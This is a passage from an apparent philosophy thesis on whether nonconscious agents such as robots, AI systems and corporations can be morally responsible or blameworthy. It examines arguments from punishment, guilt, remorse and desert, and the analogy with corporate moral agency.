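Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues from punishment instead. He asks whom we could hold responsible for a war crime committed by a weapon that chooses its own targets. He thinks that it would eventually become unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer, and so considers blaming the weapon. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting objection to such weapons "no appropriate subject of punishment". His argument that a machine can't be responsible has these steps:

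1. Anything that is morally responsible is an appropriate target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward.
2. Nothing can be an appropriate target of punishment unless it is possible to punish it.
3. What we do to something counts as punishment only if it can make that thing suffer.
4. Machines can't suffer.
5. So machines can't be morally responsible.

Sparrow considers several ways we might try to punish an intelligent machine. If it earned wages to spend on its own projects, we could dock them. We could also lock it up, give it electric shocks through the sensors that detect damage, or destroy it. He grants that these measures might satisfy our desire for revenge, but denies that they would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way we found morally compelling. A victim's relative who asked whether the machine had suffered enough would not be satisfied to hear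 that its gears needed oil or that it hadn't been able to play chess online.

He believes that machines will never be able to suffer in this way, but he doesn't try to prove it. An entity with no experience at all can't suffer as the relative wants it to, so the fourth step is hard to dispute for the entities that matter here. The first and third steps are easier to dispute.

In the first step, Sparrow moves quickly from blame to punishment. A man who forgets a friend's birthday may deserve a reproach, but nobody would be entitled to punish him. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, defends the step by treating blame as a mild form of punishment, or as an attitude that comes with a disposition to punish mildly. This fits an angry reproach, but blame isn't always angry. Shoemaker mentions an exhausted mother who dispassionately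 blames her son for something he has done many times before.

Sparrow assumes the third step because he thinks the most plausible theories of punishment require suffering. But punishment might only have to impose a loss. A court that fines a very rich man has punished him, even if he never notices that the money is gone. Sparrow could reply that fines usually hurt, and that we wouldn't call them a punishment if they never bothered anyone. But a machine that lost its wages would be less able to achieve its goals, and might behave better to avoid another fine. That would be enough if the aim of punishment were to deter or reform wrongdoers, but not if it were to make them suffer because they deserve it.

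His comparison with child soldiers shows that suffering can't be the whole explanation. Child soldiers can suffer terribly, but he thinks it would be inappropriate to punish them because they don't fully understand the moral significance of what they do, and so can't understand how the punishment is connected to the crime. A nonconscious agent with moral understanding would understand the connection but be unable to suffer.

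Sparrow adds that if we punished a machine and then found out it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. He accepts that a machine could therefore be responsible only if it was also a moral patient, and observes that this would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war in place of soldiers, because we would have to mourn the machines too. But people who think there could be moral agents that nobody can wrong will want an argument for this condition, and Sparrow supports it mainly by describing how we react to human suffering.

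### Bernáth's wrongdoer who feels nothing

For Bernáth, an agent is morally responsible if someone could, in principle, appropriately blame it for violating a moral obligation. A murderer whom nobody ever suspects is therefore still responsible. He thinks the purpose of blame is to change behaviour by making the wrongdoer feel painful emotions such as shame and guilt. If that is right, we can't appropriately blame an entity that has no emotions.

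Bernáth supports this claim with an example. You blame a woman for something she did. She tells you that she knows you blame her and that you have good reason to be angry. She feels nothing, but she sees that she should have acted differently and promises to do better. Bernáth thinks you would be baffled and would wonder whether there had been any point in blaming her, since you could just have explained why her action was unacceptable. If what she did was evil rather than merely bad, he thinks you would still be angry and would want her to feel worse.

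The woman's reaction is baffling partly because she appears to be human. When a human hurts someone and feels nothing, we suspect that she doesn't care and won't keep her promise. If we knew that the robot nurse never felt anything but always kept its resolutions, we would have no such reason to distrust its promise. The example would be a better test if we had as much evidence of the woman's concern as we could have of the robot's.

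The example also makes it easy to confuse having no reason to keep blaming someone with never having had a reason. A man who has punished himself enough for a mistake may not need more blame, but he was still at fault. Perhaps you can stop blaming the woman because she has done what you could fairly ask of her. Explaining to someone why her action was unacceptable, and expecting her to answer for it, also already looks like a form of blame. Smith, who thinks answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, would say that the woman has passed the test of a responsible agent.

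Bernáth's version with an evil action is harder to answer. If the woman had tortured someone, most people would want her to be horrified by what she had done, and would not be content with an accurate admission and a reliable promise. This suggests that at least some blame includes the thought that the wrongdoer ought to suffer.

Bernáth also builds on the claim by Purves and colleagues that machines can't act for the right reasons. He thinks a care robot may follow the rules of good care without knowing why they are good. People know why because they have felt how much rudeness and indifference can hurt. Experience also leads them to revise the moral rules they grew up with. A nurse trained to believe that patients should never see her upset might change her mind after falling ill herself and being comforted by a colleague's tears.

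Bernáth is right that people often improve their moral views in this way, but they also do so by listening to others. A robot nurse that enforced strict visiting hours could notice that patients were eating less and asking for their families, talk to the patients about it, and conclude that the rule was cruel. Bernáth accepts that engineers may be able to build machines that decide properly in morally complex situations without understanding why the rules are good. If such a machine could also criticise its own rules and explain its criticisms, he would need to show what it still didn't understand. This argument is then about moral understanding, whereas his argument from blame doesn't depend on whether the machine understands anything.

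### The Extension Argument

Bernáth thinks that anyone who wants to overcome these two arguments needs a strong case on the other side, and that the most popular case is weak. He calls it the Extension Argument. He reconstructs it mainly from works by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and a 2017 article by the legal theorist Jaap Hage, and finds incomplete versions in work by William Bechtel and John Sullins. It has four premises:

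1. Highly developed nonconscious agents do not differ from human beings in any basic way that matters to moral responsibility.
2. If there is no such difference, we should decide whether to hold humans and nonconscious agents responsible by looking at the overall effects of doing so.
3. It could turn out that holding nonconscious agents responsible has good effects overall.
4. If holding a kind of being responsible has good effects overall, then beings of that kind are responsible.

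It follows that nonconscious agents could turn out to be morally responsible.

Hage appeals to science to support the premise that there is no relevant difference between people and machines. He argues that physical events have physical causes, so experience as such has no effect on what people do. He therefore sees no reason why experience should make people responsible when machines are not. He also thinks that we attribute responsibility to one another rather than discover it.

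Dennett justifies holding people responsible by its effects. He argues that people who expect to be held responsible take fewer risks with their own characters and behave better, and he asks why anyone would care about a kind of responsibility unconnected to any social benefit. Hage adds that an intelligent program might know that it could be held responsible and take this into account when deciding what to do. Holding it responsible would then make sense for the same reason as holding people responsible.

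Bernáth objects that the scientific and the consequentialist parts of the argument undermine each other. Most people find it obvious that consciousness matters to responsibility. If science shows that we can't trust moral convictions like this one, it is unclear why we should trust the conviction that responsibility depends on effects, which is more controversial and has no experimental support.

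Defenders of the argument could say that moral convictions are generally reliable, and that we should give one up only if science refutes it. Bernáth thinks this is their best reply, but it requires very strong evidence that experience has no effects, and he doubts they have it. Physics doesn't mention experience, but if this omission proved that experience does nothing, it would also prove that experience doesn't exist. We reject that conclusion because each of us is aware of having experiences. But when a man hits his finger with a hammer and pulls his hand away, it seems just as obvious to him that the pain helped cause the movement.

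Defenders could deny that experience exists, but Bernáth points out that this would leave most consequentialists with nothing to value. Hedonists judge actions by the pleasure and pain they cause, and there would be no pleasure or pain. Others value satisfying preferences, but it is hard to see why that would be good if no one ever felt anything.

He also doubts that we could find out whether holding nonconscious agents responsible has good effects. Doing so would be a huge change in moral practice, and philosophers haven't even settled whether holding human beings responsible does more good than harm. We can't test this in a laboratory, so he recommends suspending judgment. That seems too cautious if we can try the practice in a few hospitals and observe the effects, though a small trial wouldn't show how the practice would change our idea of responsibility in the long run.

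The conflict Bernáth describes threatens Hage's defence of the premises more than the premises themselves. Someone could accept that experience has effects and still deny that it matters to responsibility, for example because a nonconscious agent could respond to the same reasons. The fourth premise is implausible however one defends the others. If scolding newborn babies improved the behaviour of their older siblings, we might have a reason to scold the babies, but they wouldn't be responsible for anything.

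Semler does not use the Extension Argument. She comes close to accepting its first premise, but not because she thinks experience has no effects. She also doesn't think an agent is responsible because it is useful to treat it as responsible. Bernáth's objections to consequentialism and to Hage's view of science therefore don't apply to her.

His argument from blame does apply to her, and the example of the wrongdoer who feels nothing is a serious attempt to meet the burden of proof she places on her critics. To answer it, she would need to show that an agent can be blameworthy without being able to feel guilty.

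In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) make a more recent argument that resembles the Extension Argument but has a more modest conclusion. They argue that blaming AI systems could serve many of the important functions of blaming humans, and that this gives us some reason to extend the practice to them. Even if they are right, the case of the babies shows that having a reason to blame something doesn't make it blameworthy. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, by Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, argues that what an AI system does can manifest its "quality of will", in Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's sense, and that the system can therefore be blameworthy in the attributability sense. This argument is closer to Semler's because it is about the system rather than the benefits of blaming it.

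Bernáth suggests that people who reject the consciousness requirement should instead try arguing, following Strawson, that a community's practices determine who is responsible. On this view, machines would be responsible if people spontaneously began to blame them. But he adds that people who came to blame machines in earnest might also have come to believe that the machines were conscious. Another difficulty is that Strawson thought we withdraw our resentment when we learn certain facts about a person, such as that he is severely deluded. If facts about people can show that we were wrong to resent them, the same should be true of machines.

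### Guilt that does its work without being felt

One reply to Bernáth is that guilt does not have to be felt. Björnsson and Hess (2017) take this approach in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, which argues that companies can be full moral agents. They ask what guilt contributes to moral agency, and whether a state other than a feeling could contribute the same thing. They call such a state a "moral equivalent" of guilt, and leave open whether it is strictly speaking guilt.

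According to Björnsson and Hess, a guilty person believes that she is to blame for something because it came from her ill will or lack of regard, and her attention keeps returning to it. She is sad or angry with herself, and she is disposed to accept harsh treatment, compensate the victim and change her ways. She responds this way mainly because she recognises that she was at fault, rather than to avoid trouble. They think guilt matters to moral agency because it moves people directly to put things right and keeps their minds on moral considerations when other concerns compete for attention.

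Björnsson and Hess imagine a chemicals company called Acme. A rival, B-Corp, publishes evidence that Acme's new production line has polluted a river. Acme investigates, and its board adopts the position that the company is responsible. It reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and starts the expensive work of assessing the damage. It does this because its policy is to make up for harm it has caused, even when that is costly. Many of its employees may think that Acme did nothing wrong, and none of them needs to feel guilty. When a fuller investigation shows that B-Corp polluted the river, Acme withdraws its apologies and retaliates, which they count as the equivalent of indignation.

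Acme's employees have feelings, and Acme relies on their understanding of what guilt calls for. The example therefore doesn't show that an entity with no experience anywhere in it could do the same. But we can apply the description of guilt to the robot nurse. Suppose it realises that it broke its promise. It tells the patient before she finds out, and stays late to help her reach her daughter. The broken promise keeps coming up when it plans its rounds, and it stops ranking an early finish above its promises. It would have done all this even if nobody could have discovered what it did. A robot that apologised only when a complaint was likely would lack the equivalent of guilt, even if it used the same words.

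Björnsson and Hess challenge their opponents to say what a painful feeling would add. The feeling is important in human beings because guilt makes them much more likely to do these things. But if the robot already does them for the right reasons, the feeling's effects can't be what makes it necessary. Someone who thinks it is necessary has to say that it matters in itself.

### Shoemaker on remorse

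Shoemaker thinks that anger at a company as such, as opposed to its executives, never finds a proper target. He lived in New Orleans in 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed eleven workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. People were furious with BP but didn't know where to direct their anger. Some boycotted BP petrol stations, but the company had sold these years earlier, so it mainly hurt the small businesses that owned them. The boycott is weak evidence for Shoemaker's view, because the protesters were mistaken about who owned the stations, and people can also be mistaken about which human being has wronged them.

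His main argument starts from forgiveness. He suggests that we can learn what angry people want from a wrongdoer by looking at what makes them stop being angry. Suppose a friend promised to help you move house and didn't turn up. Your friend might admit his fault, apologise, pay for the removal van or resolve to be more reliable. According to the psychological studies Shoemaker cites, all of these make people more likely to forgive, but sincere remorse matters by far the most. If you found out that your friend had apologised without remorse, you would probably take back your forgiveness.

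Shoemaker describes remorse as a painful acknowledgment of what one did to another person, seen from that person's point of view. To feel remorse, a friend who failed to show up to help you move has to imagine waiting among the boxes and feel something of what you felt. Someone who is angry with a wrongdoer demands this acknowledgment, and it makes no sense to demand it of an entity that can't feel. So Shoemaker concludes that such an entity is not a fitting target of angry blame, even if it has equivalents of all the intentions and actions that go with guilt.

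Other philosophers deny that blame has to ask for a feeling. Pamela Hieronymi, Matthew Talbert and Smith have treated it as a form of protest. Shoemaker explains their view with the example of an enslaved man who angrily blames the man who claims to own him. The slaveholder may be incapable of taking him seriously, and may even laugh. But the blame is entirely fitting, because the enslaved man is standing up for himself and rejecting the claim that others may treat him this way. If protest is all blame needs, we could blame a robot without expecting it to feel anything. A robot that responds to moral reasons might also take the protest seriously, which the slaveholder may be unable to do.

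Shoemaker replies that protest and blame can each occur without the other. Sister Helen Prejean, a campaigner against the death penalty, can lead a candlelight vigil outside a prison without blaming anyone. We also blame people we love for lapses, although they never doubted that we matter and there is no insulting claim to protest against. He adds that if the enslaved man's anger made the slaveholder see with horror what he had done, we would feel that it had achieved much more than a protest that left him unmoved. That is true, but the best outcome of blame doesn't establish what someone must be capable of to deserve it.

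Shoemaker accepts that protest is one kind of blame. He argues that companies are answerable, because they can judge reasons and change their policies, so we can fittingly disapprove of what they do and protest against it. They can also have the equivalent of regret, which he thinks mainly involves revising how one makes decisions. But they lack the empathy that accountability requires, and anger is fitting only towards accountable agents. Similarly, he thinks psychopaths may deserve our disdain for their cruelty without deserving our anger, a view many of their victims would find hard to accept.

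In a 2021 article on artificial moral responsibility, Daniel Tigard also draws on the idea that responsibility has several forms, and argues that we could hold AI systems responsible in some of them. If a robot nurse can explain why it put its round first, and revises that judgment when the patient objects, it makes sense to ask it to answer for its decision. Correcting or restricting it might play part of the role that sanctions play for people. This approach is useful for machines that meet only some of the conditions for moral agency. But engineers also correct lifts, so correcting a robot counts as holding it responsible only if the robot can understand why we are correcting it. And if moral agents must be accountable in Shoemaker's sense, a robot that can only be answerable is still not a moral agent.

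### Whether the robot's apology could be sincere

Gunnar Björnsson challenged Shoemaker with another example. Suppose that BP replies to an angry letter by admitting that it neglected safety. It shows that it understands the outrage, holds regular meetings about what it should have done differently, and does everything reasonable to repair the damage. Suppose also that it isn't just trying to get rid of its critics. It is hard to see what more the critics could want.

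Shoemaker answers that these are only decisions and actions, which in human beings are signs of the feeling we really want. If you wondered whether BP's apology was sincere, there would be nothing further to find out, because a company has no emotions that could make an apology sincere or insincere.

This seems wrong about sincerity. If the robot nurse apologises, the patient can ask whether it regards the broken promise as a reason to act differently or has learned that apologies reduce complaints. That question has an answer, which would show in what the robot did when no one could complain. According to *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024), people make sense of harm they suffer partly by sustaining or withdrawing resentment as they learn more about the other party's motives and character, and AI agents can disrupt this process. A robot that hid its reasons would disrupt it badly,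 but if the patient could discover those reasons, she could at least find out whether the robot had been careless or had disregarded her.

The studies of forgiveness leave the same question open. Human remorse is good evidence that someone cares about what he did and will behave better, so people might respond to it as evidence. To find out whether they want the feeling for its own sake, we would have to separate it from what it indicates, which is difficult with human wrongdoers.

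Shoemaker ends by conceding that sincerity may matter more than the feeling of remorse. He suggests that a company could show its sincerity by setting up a response that starts automatically whenever it does wrong and costs it enough to convince people that it means to make amends. He thinks this might make companies accountable to some extent. A costly response is good evidence of sincerity, but it wouldn't by itself make an apology sincere, since a company might adopt the system only to impress its customers.

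The robot nurse still couldn't truthfully tell the patient that it knew how she felt. She might reasonably want to hear this and be unable to forgive the robot without it. That is a real difference between being wronged by a person and being wronged by such a robot. But if she is still angry because the robot let her down, its inability to say this doesn't show that her anger is misplaced.

### Deserving to suffer

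Some philosophers think the pain of guilt matters because wrongdoers deserve it. Andreas Carlsson, for example, holds that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty, and that guilt is painful. On this view, an agent that can't feel pain can't be blameworthy, however well it responds to reasons.

One might reply that people can deserve what they can't receive, as a murderer who died before his trial may have deserved punishment. Bernáth considers a related case and answers that someone could have punished the dead man while he was alive. The robot nurse is different because nobody could ever have made it suffer.

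Björnsson and Hess suggest that pain satisfies our desire for retribution because it disrupts what the wrongdoer is doing and is something he wants to avoid. If an organisation tries to change its values after doing wrong, the new values will clash with its old habits and commitments. This clash will disrupt the organisation too, and motivate it to avoid such disruption. That might satisfy someone who only wants wrongdoing to have bad consequences for the wrongdoer, but it would not satisfy the relative in Sparrow's example, who wants to know whether the killer has suffered.

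The main theories of blame therefore differ on whether an agent without experience can be blameworthy, even if it has all the capacities for reasoning and understanding that Semler describes.

| Theory | What blameworthiness involves | What a nonconscious agent could satisfy | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons-based (Smith, Altehenger and colleagues) | A poor response to moral reasons, or too little concern for others | All of it, if concern need not be felt | Nothing the theory requires |
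| Communicative (McKenna; protest theories) | Being someone to whom others can address a moral demand or protest | Understanding the demand, answering it and changing its conduct | The capacity to feel resentment, which McKenna requires but protest theories do not |
| Emotion-based (Shoemaker) | Too little empathic regard for another person | The conditions for disapproval and protest, and perhaps for sincere amends | Empathy and remorse, and so the conditions for angry blame |
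| Desert-based (Carlsson) | Deserving to feel guilty, which is painful | Admitting fault and bearing the costs of putting it right | The suffering it would have to deserve |

The desert-based theory supports the charge of dilution most strongly, because it implies that Semler's nonconscious agents could be at fault but never blameworthy.

But a critic who relies on this theory must defend the claim that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, a claim many philosophers reject even for human beings. Derk Pereboom thinks nobody deserves blame or punishment merely for having done wrong, because nobody has the control over their actions that this would require. If he is right, and moral agents must be able to deserve suffering, there are no moral agents. Pereboom would keep a kind of blame that aims to protect people, reform the wrongdoer and repair relationships. The robot nurse could take part in much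 of this, since the patient could tell the robot it had let her down, and the robot could admit this and change how it treats its promises.

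## Corporations as moral agents that have no experience of their own

When people blame a company, they seem to blame something that feels nothing. In 1979 an Air New Zealand flight to Antarctica crashed into Mount Erebus, killing everyone on board. Someone had altered the autopilot's route, and the pilot would almost certainly have avoided the mountain if he had known. At the time, airlines told pilots about such changes informally, shortly before take-off, and investigators found that it was no particular person's job to tell this pilot. *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility* (Baddorf, 2016) gives the crash as a case in which a group might be guilty although none of its members seems to be.

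Many philosophers accept that companies can be responsible in this way. If they are right, there is a short argument against the consciousness requirement, which we can call the parity argument:

1. Some companies are moral agents.
2. Companies have no phenomenal consciousness.
3. So a moral agent need not have phenomenal consciousness.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the argument seems to need no zombies or future machines.

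### How a company can hold a judgment that its members reject

Peter French gave an influential early account of corporate moral agency in 1979. As Courtenage explains, French located a corporation's agency in its Corporate Internal Decision Structure, which consists of a chart of roles and responsibilities and a set of policies for making decisions. If the chart gives a manager the power to approve a new production line, and she follows the policy for doing so, the company has approved it. Telling a friend over dinner that she likes the idea would not count as an act of the company.

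This explains when a person's act counts as the company's. Christian List and Philip Pettit use majority voting to show why it is too simple to say that the company's judgments are just those of the people in charge. Suppose that Acme, the chemicals company in Björnsson and Hess's example, has three directors, who are deciding whether Acme ought to fit a filter to a waste pipe. They agree that it ought to if, and only if, the waste is dangerous and the filter would remove it.

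| | Is the waste dangerous? | Would the filter remove it? | Ought Acme to fit the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bell | Yes | No | No |
| Kim | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's views are consistent, the majority votes contradict each other: they accept both conditions for fitting the filter but reject the conclusion that Acme ought to fit it. Acme can avoid the contradiction by having its directors vote only on the two conditions and accepting whatever follows. Acme then judges that it ought to fit the filter, although two of its three directors disagree.

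If there is a third condition, all three directors can disagree with Acme's judgment. Suppose Acme ought to fit the filter only if it can also afford it, and Rao thinks it can't, while Bell and Kim think it can. Each director then rejects one of the three conditions, so none thinks Acme ought to fit the filter. But each condition still has a two-to-one majority, so Acme judges that it ought to. List notes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that when no member shares the attitude that guides a group's action, it may be implausible to hold the members responsible for that action.

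This isn't mysterious, because the directors' votes and the voting procedure together determine Acme's judgment. But we can't find out what Acme judges about the filter by asking the directors what they think about it. The example doesn't show that Acme is an agent, because a calculator could add up the votes and get the same result. To be an agent, Acme also has to act on the result, keep its later decisions consistent with it and reconsider if the evidence changes. If the directors always ignored such votes, the results would be recorded in the minutes but wouldn't really be Acme's judgments.

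### Whether a company is an agent at all

List holds that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. He thinks we have provisional grounds to believe that some companies meet these conditions, because social scientists can't explain what companies do without treating them as agents. Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, since treating them as one would explain nothing. Workers on strike are not a group agent either, because they cooperate but remain separate agents.

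Some critics think that facts about individual people can, at least in principle, explain everything a group does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* calls them methodological individualists. They can point out that economists also explain companies' behaviour by the incentives of managers and shareholders, which weakens List's claim that we can't do without corporate agents. But such explanations would not by themselves show that there is no corporate agent, since facts about brain cells may in principle explain everything Rao does, and she is still an agent.

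To be a moral agent, List adds, an entity must also be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgments, have the information to do so, and have control over its choice. He thinks well-organised companies can meet these conditions, and mentions their ethics committees and compliance departments. A company may have these only for show, so how it responds when they recommend something expensive is better evidence.

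Other critics argue that a company can't be an agent because it has no experience. Overgaard and Salice (2021), in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, hold that a state is a belief only if its owner is disposed to access its content in a conscious judgment. On this view, groups literally have no beliefs if they aren't conscious. Baddorf uses the phenomenal intentionality hypothesis to argue that Acme's minutes and databases don't belong to any mind of Acme's, because Acme has no felt states for them to connect to. He accepts that these records are about things, as written sentences are, but only because an ideal observer would find it useful to interpret them that way. He denies that anything could become accountable because it was useful to treat it that way.

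Baddorf is right that usefulness doesn't make anything accountable. But someone who thinks Acme is an agent can deny that the content of its records depends on an observer. A record that the river is polluted leads Acme to close a pipe, whether or not anyone finds it useful to interpret Acme as believing anything. This reply assumes that playing such a causal role is enough to make a state about the river, which supporters of phenomenal intentionality deny. We have to settle that dispute before we can use companies as a counterexample to their view.

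### Hess's three Kantian standards

The Kantians Haksar describes exclude robots and states from moral agency because these have no inner life. Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, argues that companies can still meet Kantian standards for moral agency without phenomenal consciousness. She thinks a company's structure embodies "a logically coherent set of commitments about fact and value" (quoted in Courtenage), which reliably guides what the company does. She considers three accounts of what Kantian moral agency requires, each stricter than the last.

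On the least demanding account, an agent must be able to act on principles that everyone could act on, and to treat humanity as an end in itself, which roughly means not using people merely as tools. Acme could do both by following a policy of telling customers about every defect it knows of. Any company could adopt the same policy, which leaves customers free to decide for themselves.

A stricter account requires the agent to give itself these principles, treat its own "humanity" as an end and act out of respect for the moral law. Acme might meet the first requirement by adopting its policy through its own procedures, without pressure from a regulator. Humanity here means something like the capacity for rational choice, so Acme might meet the second by refusing a contract that let a customer make all its safety decisions. It might show respect for the moral law by repaying people it had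 overcharged, even after its lawyers advised that nobody could make it pay. A critic could object that Kant described respect as a feeling, although one that reason produces. Hess's argument requires that the feeling's role, putting duty above self-interest, matter more than the feeling itself. The same issue arose over whether guilt has to be felt.

The strictest account requires an agent to draw, as far as necessary, on information and insights that come from empathy. Suppose Acme sends an engineer to meet families who live by the river. What she hears upsets her, and she reports that parents no longer let their children near the water, which no chemical test would have revealed. Acme changes its plans. It has used empathy without feeling any, as Hess's position requires, but only because the engineer, who is part of Acme, felt something. A robot could also read her report, but she would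 be its adviser rather than part of it.

### Whether there is anything it is like to be a company

Companies have something like access consciousness. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) observes that we can ask what the FBI was aware of during an investigation. He also says that his own university "sleeps" through the vacation and wakes up only in an emergency, such as a scandal in the press. But he doubts that a company has any significant experience. He bases his argument on integrated information theory, a controversial theory on which a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another.

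The theory measures this dependence with Φ (phi). In the simplified version List uses, we divide a system into two parts, fix the present state of one and set the other at random. We measure, in bits, how uncertain the next state of the fixed part is. We repeat this with the roles reversed and add the two figures. Φ is the total for the division whose parts depend on each other least, allowing for their size.

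For example, if two switches each copy the other's position, a switch's current position doesn't help us predict its next one. That leaves one bit of uncertainty for each switch, so Φ is 2. If each switch instead reverses its own position every time, we can predict either one without the other, so Φ is 0.

List expects a company's Φ to be far below even that of a mouse's brain. Its departments depend much less on one another than on their own staff. If one director began to vote at random, the others would adapt and the board would still function fairly well. Most of the company's information processing also happens inside people's heads, not between them. Integrated information theory also holds that when one system is nested inside another, only the level with the highest Φ is conscious. In a company, that would presumably be the level of the individual members.

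Nobody has calculated Φ for a company, so this is an informed guess. Eric Schwitzgebel, who rejects the principle about nested systems, argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Kramer's *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List is too quick, and that groups could at least in principle be integrated enough. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a possible system that would have a very high Φ even though it only crunches numbers mechanically. List answers that his argument requires only that a high Φ be necessary for a high level of consciousness, not that it be sufficient.

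List also grants that global workspace theory would allow a group to be conscious if it had the right kind of central store, but he suspects that the theory explains only access consciousness. If he is wrong, a defender of the consciousness requirement could accept companies as moral agents by arguing that the relevant ones are conscious. Few people would want to call Acme conscious, so the premise that companies have no experience is more secure than the premise that they are moral agents.

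### What the members' experience contributes

Semler does not rely on companies to support her view. She points out that a company's members are conscious even though the company isn't conscious as a group, and defenders of the consciousness requirement might say that the members' consciousness makes group agency possible. They could then revise the requirement to say that a moral agent must have experiences or have members who do. Acme would meet the revised requirement, but the robot nurse would not. The revision isn't merely a way to avoid a counterexample, because Acme learns why poisoned water matters from people who would hate to drink it.

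Stephanie Collins develops a similar idea in *I, Volkswagen* (2022). She argues that we don't blame robots because an agent can be blameworthy only if it is capable of what she calls moral self-awareness. Companies seem to lack this capacity too, but their human members are parts of them, and Collins thinks that under certain conditions a company's self-awareness can occur in a member. When Acme's chair realises with dismay that "we poisoned the river", the awareness might then be Acme's as well as her own.

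Baddorf would reply that the chair's experience can't give Acme a mind. He discusses Otto, who has a poor memory and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. Even if the notebook is literally part of Otto's mind, as some philosophers think, it would be odd to conclude that Otto and his notebook together make up a second mind that shares Otto's experiences. Similarly, if Acme's files have the right connections to the chair's experiences, they are part of her mind and not of Acme's. Collins therefore has to explain how the same awareness can belong to both the chair and Acme. There may also be no dismay to share if Acme fails to fit the filter, because each director thinks it had no duty to fit one, even though Acme has violated its own judgment.

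We can test whether the members' experience matters by supposing that philosophical zombies replaced everyone at Acme overnight. The meetings, reports and apologies would go on exactly as before. Someone who thinks Acme would still be a moral agent doesn't believe that the members' experience was necessary, while someone who disagrees presumably believes that zombies can't be moral agents either. Because every actual company has conscious members, the parity argument doesn't let us avoid the question about zombies.

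The argument does have some force against the narrower claim, which Sparrow makes about machines, that whatever we hold responsible must itself be able to suffer. Anyone who accepts that Acme itself can be blameworthy can't also hold that view.

### List's comparison with AI systems

List applies his account of companies to AI. He regards a group agent as a kind of AI system whose hardware is social instead of electronic. He argues that if a company can be fit to be held responsible, an electronic system that met the same conditions could be too. He has in mind a system we could reason with, just as we can challenge a company's decision and ask the company to justify it.

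The comparison between companies and AI systems is most likely to fail because companies have human members and AI systems do not. A company may respond to moral reasons only because some of its members do. List answers that it matters only whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, not how, and that an AI system would simply need a different mechanism. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that no artefact could be responsible. But a company can acquire an understanding of cruelty and promises by hiring people who already have it, whereas engineers would have to find a way to give it to a robot. Responsible companies are therefore only weak evidence that anyone could build a responsible robot.

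In another respect, robots may have a better claim than corporations to be moral agents. Acme's directors determine its judgments by voting, so it is doubtful whether Acme is an agent distinct from them. A robot's designers only cause its states. List compares the designers to parents, who shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. Hakli and Mäkelä also treat robots and collectives alike, but conclude that neither is morally responsible.

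### Whether corporate responsibility dilutes the concept

Some philosophers reject corporate moral agency altogether, including David Rönnegard, in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), and Amy Sepinwall, who emphasises that corporations have no emotions. The critics' best argument concerns who bears the blame. If Tommy is to blame for wrecking Marvin's house, he is the one who should feel guilty and pay for it. If a court fines Acme, the shareholders lose money and some employees may lose their jobs, including people who opposed the pollution or joined the company afterwards. It is possible that none of the people who suffer did anything wrong. So when we say that Acme deserves the fine, we may just mean that some of its people do. If we mean that Acme itself deserves it, we have to give up the idea that whoever deserves a penalty is the one who suffers it.

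Punishing a person also hurts the innocent, since Tommy's children suffer if he goes to prison. But Tommy suffers too, whereas Acme can lose only things like a licence or the chance to carry out its plans. Whether such losses are enough depends on whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer, as it does for the robot nurse.

The test for dilution gives a mixed result. If Acme can recognise and respond to moral reasons, it had an obligation to the people downstream, it wronged them by polluting their water, and they can demand an explanation and reject the one it gives. Baddorf accepts much of this. Like Shoemaker, he thinks companies can be answerable but not accountable, though he also allows that their characters can deserve disdain.

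He adds that Björnsson and Hess's functional guilt shows only that a company is answerable. A gym teacher may embarrass a pupil into noticing his mistakes, apologising to his team and playing better, although the pupil has done nothing morally wrong. But Björnsson and Hess also require the guilty party to recognise that it showed ill will or too little regard for others, which a pupil who plays badly need not do.

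If Smith is right that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, a company that is answerable for what it does is responsible in the full sense. But someone who infers that such a company also deserves angry blame has diluted the concept, if Shoemaker and Baddorf are right. It would be worse to call a company responsible merely because nobody else is, as people might be tempted to after a disaster like the one on Mount Erebus. List himself warns against this, since a hurricane doesn't become responsible for the damage it causes just because no human is.

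A different worry about dilution is that companies seem to have duties without being owed anything for their own sake. List accepts this. He and Pettit hold that a company should have only those rights that serve individual people. List doesn't criticise contracts or treaties on this ground, but he thinks it would justify limits on corporate free speech. He suggests that companies differ from people here because only an entity capable of experience matters morally in its own right. On his view, a company can be a moral agent without being a moral patient. Haksar thought this possible only in a weak sense of "moral agent", but people can demand an explanation from Acme without thinking that closing it down would wrong it.

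## Positions between full moral agency and none

Shoemaker and Baddorf think a company can be answerable for what it does without being accountable for it, which makes it hard to say whether the company is a moral agent. The same difficulty arises with children, some adults and perhaps some animals. Semler deals with such cases by dividing the concept. Stretching "moral agent" to cover a child would make the term less informative about adults, whereas two narrower terms could each keep a definite meaning.

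### Acting wrongly and being to blame

In Semler's thesis, a deontic moral agent is an entity whose actions can be morally right or wrong. It must be capable of intentional action and have moral concepts. A patch of ice may make a pedestrian slip and hurt his back, but the ice does nothing wrong, because it doesn't act. A lion that kills a gazelle does act, but it has no concept of wrongness, so we don't hold it to a rule against killing. Following moral rules isn't enough to make someone a moral agent. Semler gives the example of a toddler who shares his toys only so that others will play with him, and would stop if that got him more playtime.

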